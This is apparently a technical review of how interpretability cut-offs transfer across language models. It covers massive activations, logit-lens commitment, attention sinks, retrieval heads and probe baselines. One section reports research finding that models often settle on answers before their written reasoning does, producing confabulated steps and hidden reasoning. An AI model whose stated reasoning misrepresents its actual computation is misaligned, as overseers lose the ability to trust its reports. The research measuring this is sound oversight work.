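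| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Removing the massive activations was catastrophic in six of the 17 models, raised perplexity 10- to 25-fold in three, and raised it by at most 11% in the other eight. Replacing the activations with their averages made almost no difference in any of the models. So the activations seem to be nearly constant in all 17, but only some models seem to depend on them at the point in the network where they were removed.

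Neither the size of a model's massive activations nor its family predicts how much removing them harms the model. Gemma-3-12B has activations too large for the usual 16-bit format and barely changes without them, whereas LLaMA-2-7B collapses after losing values of around 2,600 or less. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B respond very differently despite belonging to the same family. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator, but they noticed that removal tends to do more harm where the activations appear suddenly in early layers, stay constant and then disappear suddenly near the end.

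This pattern suggests a weakness in the test, because the researchers zeroed the activations only at the layer where they first appear. If a model builds them up over many layers, as OPT does, later layers may put them back. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces activations that appear suddenly to one or two early modules, which add extreme values to the residual stream that remain until late modules cancel them. Zeroing at a single layer should work well on those activations. The collapse of LLaMA-2-7B is therefore stronger evidence that it needs massive activations than a small effect in the other models is that they don't.

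A related experiment on weights has the same problem. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) zeroed the few MLP weights that produce the massive activations in an early layer. In Llama-3-70B, removing the weights behind the five largest values raised average perplexity from 5.4 to 7,707. Gemma-2 models lost almost no accuracy, even when the researchers removed both weight matrices entirely. Oh and colleagues connect this to the extra normalisation layers in Gemma 2. But Gemma-2-2B did badly when Owen and colleagues removed the activations themselves. The most likely explanation is that the model needs its massive activations, but they don't all come from one MLP.

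Whether a model passes the rule also depends on the input. Many models are designed to receive a special token at the start of every text, but Sun and colleagues left it out by default. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when they included the token. These models also predict text much worse without it (the perplexity of Gemma-7B rises from 6.4 to 311 million), so the original procedure would have tested them while they were malfunctioning.

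The link to attention sinks also varies. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that preventing massive activations from forming in LLaMA3 8B removed the sinks completely. In the small models tested in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), adding a gate halved the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, but the sinks weakened by only 17%, which was within the variation between training runs. Since both averages are below 100, the rule would probably not have detected the change.

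Training experiments give mixed results on whether models need massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with extra learned vectors in its attention modules to serve as constants, and the massive activations disappeared without raising perplexity. When Owen and colleagues tried this on a LLaMA-style model with 1 billion parameters, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512, and they counted the attempt as unsuccessful. But the median also rose, from 0.8 to 3.1, so the ratio of largest to median fell to about 490 and the model would no longer meet the rule. Another method, which rescales the weights during training, cut the largest activation to 235 but also lowered the median to 0.2, so the model still met the rule.

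*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output, and the massive activations formed again inside it. The paper takes this as evidence that the activations have a function. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, however, suppressed them by changing the models' design, without making the models worse at predicting text. Both results make sense if the models need some constant signal and large activations are only one way of supplying it.

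## Answer probability and attention weights: fixed cut-offs on scores between 0 and 1

Activations can be any size, so cut-offs of 6 and 100 mean different things in different models. Probabilities and attention weights always lie between 0 and 1, and researchers have had more success using the same cut-offs for them across models.

### The logit lens and the 0.3 cut-off

After the last layer, a language model normalises the latest token's vector and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a number z, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

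p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The logit lens applies the same steps to the vector from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses the lens to test whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. The researchers gave nine models questions from seven benchmarks, split the reasoning into steps, and read the probability of the correct answer after each step. They count the model as committed to the answer when this probability exceeds 0.3. On average, in 61.9% of steps, the model had either both committed to the answer and stated it in the text, or done neither. Five detectors, which can overlap, sort the mismatches into types.

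| Type of mismatch | What sets off the detector | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability changes a lot, but the answer in the text doesn't | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The probability and the text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of mismatches ends with no correction in the text | 5.2% |
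| Premature convergence | Commitment comes at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

### The transfer test

Moving the commitment cut-off anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 hardly mattered. Across eight of the models, average agreement stayed between 55.6% and 55.8%, and the models kept the same order. (The paper's main table gives an average of 62.7% for these eight models, so the two analyses must differ in some way.)

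The likely reason is that few steps give the answer a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. If the answer has one serious rival and leads it by d logits, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). For the probability to go from 0.1 to 0.5, d only has to rise from −2.2 to 0, which is a small change when logits can differ by ten or more.

The researchers also tested the detectors' own cut-offs, which they had set on 50 held-out examples. They put Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B in one group and six models built on Qwen2.5 in another, then compared each type's share of detections between the groups. They had decided to accept differences of up to 10%. The largest difference was 3.4%, and it reached only 3.48% when they varied the cut-offs by 25% and 50%. The held-out Gemma 3 12B also had almost the same share of confabulated steps as the main models.

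This is good evidence that the overall picture doesn't depend on one model family, but the 10% limit is generous. The difference of 3.4 percentage points was in premature convergence, which makes up only 1.4% of detections. If the test used the same mismatches as the main results, premature convergence made up about 4.3% of the first group and 0.9% of the second, nearly a fivefold difference.

Grouping the models also hides how much they vary. The share of confabulated steps ranges from 37.4% in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to 75.4% in Qwen 3.5 9B. The group containing Qwen 3.5 9B came close to the other group's average only because Llama 3.1 8B had a much lower share. In Gemma 3 12B, commitment and text agreed on 92.6% of steps in ProsQA, a planning benchmark, while agreement was below 37% in all nine main models.

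### Equal shares, unequal error rates

A false positive here is a step where the probability exceeds 0.3 but the model hasn't committed to the answer. The false-positive rate can differ between models even when the shares are stable. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 steps before stating an answer. The first has committed on 300 steps, and the detector flags exactly those. The second has committed on 200, and the detector flags those and 100 of the other 800. Both models appear to commit on 300 steps, and their mismatches could divide into types in the same proportions, but the false-positive rates are 0% and 12.5%.

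This matters for the paper's comparisons between models. The share of confabulated steps falls from 57.6% in Qwen2.5-32B to 37.4% in the DeepSeek model built on it. The researchers attribute this fall to the reasoning training. They may be right, but a change in the detectors' error rates could produce a similar fall.

The closest thing to a false-positive check is a comparison with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt and uses the text the model generates to interpret it. On 8,864 steps from three models, the lens reported a commitment that Patchscopes didn't find on 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at final layers. This suggests that false positives are rare overall, but the figures pool the three models. If one model accounted for all the disagreements, its rate could be about 4.5% at final layers. The figures are also percentages of all steps,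 whereas a false-positive rate counts only the steps without a commitment.

### The collapse on Gemma 3 27B

Neither the sweep from 0.1 to 0.5 nor the comparison of two groups included the ninth model, Gemma 3 27B. All 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated steps, and changing the commitment cut-off didn't help.

This failure is easy to miss because the definition of a confabulated step requires the answer's probability to stay nearly constant, but not to be high. If the probability stays near zero throughout, every step that comes after the text states the answer is classed as confabulated, so a failed detector can look like an extreme case of the paper's main finding. The failure doesn't seem common in the other models, since the average probability was 0.85 in a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps.

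The researchers blame logit soft-capping, which keeps logits between −c and c by replacing z with c × tanh(z/c). Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) report describes a cap of 50 in the attention modules and 30 at the final layer. But according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google replaced soft-capping in Gemma 3 with QK-norm, which normalises the vectors that attention compares. QK-norm works only inside attention, so the report's statement doesn't strictly rule out a remaining cap at the final layer.

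Even so, soft-capping is a poor explanation for the collapse, because the report describes the same basic design for the 12B and 27B models, and the detectors worked on the 12B. A final cap of 30 would also be too weak to cause it. If two tokens had logits of 30 and 20, the cap would reduce them to 22.8 and 17.5, and the leading token's probability, counting only those two, would fall from 99.995% to 99.5%. Gemma 3's huge activations don't explain the difference either, because the 12B model has them too. The cause remains unknown.

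### Why normalised scores carry over better

Rescaling that leaves a model's output unchanged can move an activation across a fixed cut-off, but it can't change the final probabilities, because they are the output. Probabilities add up to 1, so no model can give more than three tokens a probability above 0.3 at the same time.

The argument is weaker for middle layers, because training rewards accurate probabilities only at the final layer. Suppose two models favour the same token at a middle layer, but one has logits twice as large. If the model with smaller logits gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the other gives them 0.845 and 0.155. A cut-off of 0.2 would then count the second token in the first model but not in the other.

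Attention weights also come from a softmax. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each available token, and doubling the queries while halving the keys leaves the weights unchanged. But the weights must sum to 1 across the available tokens, so their typical size depends on the length of the text.

### Attention sinks

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) say a head has an attention sink if the first token receives an average attention weight above 0.3 from all the tokens in a text. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value, and chose 0.3 because it was strict without being too sensitive to text length. They still fix the length when comparing models, for example at 64 tokens.

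The length matters because it changes the baseline, which is the score the first token would get if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens, the baseline is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)/T, or 0.074 for 64 tokens and 0.003 for 3,000. The cut-off is therefore about 4 times the baseline in the short text and about 100 times in the long one.

At 64 tokens, the rule detected sinks in 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. As a negative control, Gu and colleagues also tried texts that repeat a single token. No sinks should appear in models where this repetition gives every position the same vector. The share fell to zero in the Mistral and LLaMA models but stayed at 62% in GPT2-XL, presumably because GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so the first token can still stand out.

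Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested the first-token score on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. Some earlier work had treated heads with a strong sink as inactive, which would mean that switching them off does no harm. The researchers switched off the heads with the highest scores and recorded how many they could remove while keeping accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU within 1% of the original. They compared the first-token score with 11 others, and the best was usually the size of a head's output divided by the average for its layer.

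| Model | Heads removed using first-token attention | Heads removed using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

Choosing the best of 11 scores for each model somewhat favours the last column. But the large variation in the middle column shows that first-token attention doesn't identify inactive heads equally well across models. One reason is that the attention sink isn't always the first token. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second, and OLMo 2 models often use another token as well as the first.

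Even within a single model, the required cut-off varied between datasets. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a first-token cut-off of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.265 on the physical-reasoning test PIQA and 0.109 on the pronoun test WinoGrande. A cut-off of 0.3 would flag fewer than 15% on all three. MMLU prompts are about 3,000 tokens long, which probably explains part of the difference. The cut-offs for head output relative to the layer average were much closer together, at 0.457, 0.435 and 0.473.

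Varying the cut-off within one experiment is a weaker test. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) does this for sinks and reports the same overall trends at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the 0.3 cut-off to Mamba, which has no ordinary attention, by computing an equivalent of attention weights. These weights don't go through a softmax, so they needn't add up to 1, and 0.3 no longer means 30% of a token's attention.

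Another option is to compare the attention a token receives with the average. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink token as one whose total exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. This adjusts for length, but with a factor of 1,000, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can qualify. Each token distributes one unit of attention, so the average received is 1 and the maximum is the number of tokens.

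### A shared cut-off for image tokens

Models that accept images can have sinks among the image tokens too. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) detects them using the cosine similarity between an image token's key and the text sink's key. This score runs from −1 to 1, and the cut-off is 0.5 for all ten models. In the seven models with substantial image sinks, AUROC was at least 0.99.

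The cut-off worked less consistently across models than the ranking did. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, any cut-off from 0.4 to 0.9 flagged every sink, and about 60% and 80% of the flagged tokens, respectively, were sinks. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra tokens in Qwen3-VL are weaker sinks. Pixtral-12B has a single sink, but about ten tokens passed the cut-off, and only a value above 0.8 isolated the sink. In Gemma 4, fewer than half of the flagged tokens were sinks at any cut-off.

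A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still flag more ordinary tokens than sinks, because sinks are so rare. An image can have 3,000 tokens and only one to five sinks, so a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags about 30 tokens.

### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in a text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) scores each head by the share of the requested tokens that it copies, and counts it as a retrieval head if its score is above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold in each model, although the models had very different numbers of heads. *DeCoRe* (2024) found similar consistency, with just under 50 heads reaching 0.1 in every model it examined.

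*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) applied the 0.1 cut-off to a simpler score in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score is how often a head's strongest attention falls on a passphrase hidden in a long text. The cut-off flagged 4.1% of heads in LLaMA-2, 4.6% in LLaMA-3.1, 7.5% in Qwen2.5 and 8.5% in OLMo-2. Switching off the flagged heads reduced recall of the passphrase from 100% to 0% in OLMo-2 and to 58% in Qwen2.5, while switching off the same number of random heads had no effect. The cut-off therefore finds important heads in both models, though it may miss some in Qwen2.5. But which heads pass it depends heavily on how the score is defined. A stricter version, based on attention while the model writes the answer, flagged sets of heads that overlapped with the original sets by only 47% in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5.

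Some researchers choose the number of heads by measuring how switching them off affects the model's behaviour. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) switched off the highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that performance collapsed when more than 60 were off. The 0.1 cut-off selected 40 heads, which is within the range the paper reports as suitable. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) instead takes the top 5% of heads, because removing 1% left much of the retrieval ability intact and removing 10% made the output more repetitive.

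Taking the same number of heads from every model can be misleading. Bayram disabled part of the position information in Mistral-7B's retrieval heads. Doing this to about 31% of the heads lowered recall by 0.5 percentage points, which looks like no effect, but doing it to all of them lowered recall by 69 points.

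## Probe accuracy compared with control labels and untrained networks

Probe accuracy also lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. A probe can reach 90% accuracy for several reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

### What raises a probe's accuracy

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how balanced the labels are. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, studied five language tasks with GPT-2. Always guessing the most common label gives 12.6% accuracy for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), but 78.3% for coreference, which asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing. An accuracy of 80% is therefore far above this baseline for parts of speech but barely above it for coreference. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained probes to count open brackets in Python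 code, where most nesting is shallow. Accuracy was already 86% at the input layer of Pythia-160M. Jiang also reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the separate labels, because the two measures differed by up to 55 percentage points on this task.

A linear probe can fit random labels more easily when activations have more dimensions, because each dimension gives it another weight to adjust. Suppose three training examples have activations of 1, 2 and 3 in a single dimension, with random labels of yes, no and yes. No cut-off can separate the 2 from both the 1 and the 3. If a second dimension of pure noise has values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the probe can subtract the second value from 0.6, which gives scores of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2. By answering yes to positive scores, it gets all three labels right.

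In general, a probe fits n labels if it solves the n equations

w·h₁ = y₁, …, w·hₙ = yₙ,

where each y is +1 for yes or −1 for no. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, a solution exists for any labels, provided that no activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Only the sign of the score has to be right, so in practice a wide probe can usually fit random labels with almost two examples per dimension.

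A probe that memorises its training examples is no better than guessing on new examples with random labels. A larger training set makes memorising harder, but it also lets the probe learn which label usually goes with each word, and this knowledge carries over to new examples. "The" is almost always an article, so a probe that can recognise words will tag parts of speech well even if the network has learned no grammar.

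### Control labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how far a probe can get by memorising words. For part-of-speech tagging, it works as follows:

1. For every distinct word, draw one of the 45 possible tags at random, using the frequencies of the real tags.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in both the training and the test sentences.
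3. Train a probe of the same design on these control labels and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.
4. Subtract this from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Control labels are arbitrary, so "cat" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. No network could have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training set.

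Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that use a word's context. On the first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise.

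They then compared the two ELMo layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The control accuracies in the table are calculated from the other two columns of the paper's results.

| Activations | Linear: real tags | Linear: control tags | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real tags | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
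| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the accuracies differ by at most 0.9 points, while the selectivities differ by up to 10.8. Which layer looks better also depends on the measure. A cut-off of 97% accuracy would select only layer 1, and a cut-off of 30 points of selectivity would select only layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 does slightly better on the real tags because word identity is easier to extract there, and that probes on layer 2 have to rely more on information the network has derived from context.

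They report the same pattern for a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, but their results support this only for the MLP probe. With the simpler probe, selectivity was 6.7 for layer 1 and 6.2 for layer 2.

Selectivity also depends on the probe's design. When Hewitt and Liang limited the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units, its selectivity on ELMo's first layer rose from 4.5 to 16.6, while its accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points. A fixed selectivity cut-off therefore requires the same probe design each time it is applied.

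### An objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at learning the task by itself. They argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between a tag T and an activation vector R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after seeing it. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest error gives the closest estimate of H(T | R), however complex the probe is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the vectors contain the structure or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the vectors.

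They still want a baseline, so they replace the control task with a control function c, which removes some of the information from the vector. Their version keeps only the identity of the word and discards its context. The gain is what the full vector adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

If knowing the word leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about its tag and knowing the full vector leaves 0.25, the gain is 0.05 bits. The estimated gain can be negative even though the true gain can't. For example, if the probe on the full vectors overestimates the remaining uncertainty by 0.1 bits and the probe on the word alone estimates it exactly, the estimated gain is −0.05 bits.

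Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate than the control in only five languages. For labelling grammatical relations between words, they did better in all the languages, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task, since most words are unambiguous.

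The argument about information is sound, but it leaves little to compare between models. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT gives every token in every sentence a unique vector, which would mean that each vector contains all the information in its sentence. The vectors from an untrained copy of BERT would contain just as much if they were also unique. Training changes how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a formal definition of this ease. Until it has one, comparisons between models have to rely on limited probes and measured baselines.

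### Control accuracy depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. Control accuracy might therefore depend only on the probe, in which case a researcher could measure it once and reuse it. Li and colleagues tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used linear and MLP probes, as well as a prompting method that trains a short prefix of vectors to make GPT-2 itself output the tag.

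| Method | GPT-2 weights | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | trained | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| Linear probe | random | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |
| MLP probe | trained | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| MLP probe | random | 47.9% | 45.7% | 2.2 |
| Prompting | trained | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 |
| Prompting | random | 13.1% | 7.7% | 5.5 |

The control tags are meaningless in both networks, but accuracy on them fell by 13 points with the linear probe, 24 with the MLP and 67 with prompting. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe must be able to tell the words apart, and the network affects how easy that is.

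The direction of the effect varies. In the ELMo experiment, control accuracy was highest in the untrained network, probably because that network still received ELMo's trained word vectors. Li and colleagues, by contrast, randomised all of GPT-2, including its embeddings.

A control accuracy measured on one model can't serve as the baseline for another. If we subtract layer 1's control accuracy of 71.2% from layer 2's accuracy of 96.6%, layer 2's selectivity comes out as 25.4 instead of 31.4, which is lower than layer 1's. The same mistake with the linear probe on GPT-2 would give the random network a selectivity of about −10.

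Measuring a separate control for each model fixes this error, but selectivity still doesn't measure only learned grammar. The untrained network in the ELMo experiment had a selectivity of 20.6 even though it had learned nothing about context. Real tags are easier to learn than control tags if similar words have similar vectors, because similar words tend to share a real tag but get control tags at random.

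Two reasonable baselines can rank the same methods differently. Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained network, but the best by the difference in accuracy between trained and random networks on the real tags, which is 81 points for prompting, 51 for the linear probe and 46 for the MLP.

### Untrained networks as a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for testing interpretability methods on networks with random weights much more widely. Such a network can serve as a case in which any finding has to be false, as the dead salmon did in the brain-scanning study.

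The paper collects evidence that many methods fail this test. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, can look just as plausible after researchers randomise the weights. Probes recover information from random networks with high accuracy, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features with only a few active at a time, find apparently interpretable features in them. Even methods that intervene on a network's internal computation can produce explanations for random networks.

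Correcting for multiple tests was enough to remove the false positives in the dead salmon's brain scan. The paper considers it harder to deal with a result that is far above chance but no better than a random network would give. It proposes applying the same method to many randomised copies of the network and counting how many score at least as high as the original. The paper tries this with 100 copies in three probing experiments.

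- **Sentiment in BERT.** Using 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers came closer.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Using 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names. Here the copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers did better and were clearly ahead by the end.

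The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT hasn't learned about sentiment. Ten-fold cross-validation leaves 900 training sentences for 768 dimensions, so a linear probe without strong constraints could fit almost any training labels and might do badly on new sentences, whatever the network. The part-of-speech result doesn't mean that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. According to the paper, much of that information is already in the word embeddings and remains after the random layers.

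Probe accuracy on an untrained network depends heavily on the task. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia-6.9B through training on a task where a sentence mentions two people and the model has to work out which of them receives something. A probe was 92.8% accurate before training began, so with a 90% threshold, the property would have counted as present in a model that had learned nothing. *Inside the Loop* (2026) tested a small model on following a chain of links through a permutation, and probes on an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance. Following the links takes several steps of computation, which random layers are very unlikely to perform.

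Probe scores on untrained networks also depend on the architecture. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) probed models of brain scans for the site where each scan was made, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Untrained networks of three architectures scored 0.916, 0.973 and 0.987, averaged over three random starts, so only two of them would pass a cut-off of 0.95. In the main comparison, an untrained network scored 0.956, higher than two trained networks of the same design, which scored 0.948 and 0.926.

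One untrained copy of a model may not be enough to judge how much training helped. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared models of brain-wave recordings with untrained twins and found that the twin did at least as well in 9 of 23 comparisons on four tasks. But scores from two random starts of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. On the task where training helped most consistently, it raised the scores of five of the six models by 0.032 to 0.065, not much more than the average difference between two random starts.

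The number of training examples can also change the comparison. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work in which an untrained network did almost as well as a trained one at part-of-speech tagging, but the trained network did clearly better when the probe had less training data. Cutting the labels to 10% did not give trained models a similar advantage in the brain-wave study. The difference between a model and its untrained twin grew noticeably in 5 of 18 cases, and the trained model was ahead in only 2 of those 5.

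### Choosing a null for a probe

Each baseline answers a different question, so the right choice depends on the claim.

| Baseline | What the researcher changes | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which input has which label | The activations are related to the labels in some way |
| Control task | Labels become random for each word or position | The probe does more than memorise a label for each word or position |
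| Untrained copy | All the weights | Training made the property easier to extract |
| Trained embeddings with random layers | The weights after the embeddings | The trained layers add to what the word vectors provide |
| Word features, or another model's activations | The probe's input | The model's activations offer more than the text readily gives away |

The easiest baseline to compute is a probe's accuracy with shuffled labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this for each of 13 models, using a probe that sorts the evidence a model has received into three states. Accuracy with shuffled labels averaged between 0.326 and 0.341 in every model, close to the one-third expected from guessing, while accuracy with the real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. Subtracting the baseline would therefore hardly change the comparison between models. Shuffling also destroys any link between the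 words and the labels, so this baseline can't be used to measure how much of the real accuracy comes from the words.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of what a shuffled-label control can miss. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which of two kinds of response the model would give, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866. At the later layers, it beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. But a probe on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which had been given only the prompts, reached 0.72 because some prompts were more ambiguous than others. The smaller model's probe therefore achieved about 60% of the large model's advantage over guessing. According to the paper, part of the remaining 14 points may also come from the large model processing the prompts in more detail.

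Word features test for the same problem without a second model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses them alongside shuffled labels and a random projection, which compresses the activations to 64 dimensions. The projection keeps some of the original information, so the paper treats it as a comparison rather than a chance baseline. Projecting activations from models of different widths to the same number of dimensions would also give their probes the same number of weights.

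A control task has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which will recover the correct answer. The likely shortcut is position in the reasoning, because activations from some positions succeed more often than others. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on these shuffled labels, with an average difference (selectivity) of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

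Selectivity figures from different papers may not be comparable, because the term now covers several baselines. Jiang calculates selectivity with labels shuffled across whole sequences, and finds control accuracies at the level expected from position alone. Hewitt and Liang instead assign each word a random tag, which a linear probe on ELMo could learn with 71% accuracy.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null. These can test whether individual dimensions have a special meaning, but they are useless for an ordinary linear probe, because if a rotation turns h into Qh, the rotated weights Qw give exactly the same score as w gave on h.

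Some studies measure a baseline for each model but use the same threshold for all of them. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for single dimensions whose sign separates 50 words for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. Picking the best of thousands of dimensions raises the chance level well above 0.5, so they repeated the search with 100 random sets of words in each model. The 95th percentile of these scores was between 0.631 and 0.651 in all four models. Their fixed threshold of 0.75 is well above that range, so it suits all four.

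Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested whether 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For each combination of model and data, they fitted 100 probes on different random samples and compared them with probes fitted to shuffled labels. They counted a result as a success if the real probes were significantly more accurate and their average was at least 5 points higher. They chose this margin by testing probes at the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is nothing to detect. Those probes scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the shuffled-label probes. The 5-point margin is about three times the largest of these excesses, which leaves some room for models whose results vary more.

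## Permutation tests of the same probe result in five language models

Comparing a probe once with shuffled labels gives a rough baseline. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a p-value. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe this as a test of whether a classifier has found real structure in the data. For a probe, it works as follows:

1. Fit the probe to the real labels and compute its score, such as its accuracy on held-out examples.
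2. Shuffle the labels, so that each example keeps its activations but gets a random example's label.
3. Refit the probe from scratch to the shuffled labels and compute the score in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled scores, and count how many are at least as high as the real one. Call this number b.
5. Compute p = (1 + b) / (K + 1).

The added 1 counts the real labelling. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1) / (K + 1).

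Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated the effect of leaving out the 1 and using b/K. With 20 shuffles and a 5% significance level, a result then passes if b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The error is worse with many tests. In a test of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has a real effect, and no correction for multiple tests can raise a p-value of zero.

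With the 1 included, p can't go below 1/(K + 1). Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. The formula is exact if all the shuffles differ from each other and from the real labelling, according to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014). If repeats are allowed, the p-value is slightly too high, which makes the test conservative.

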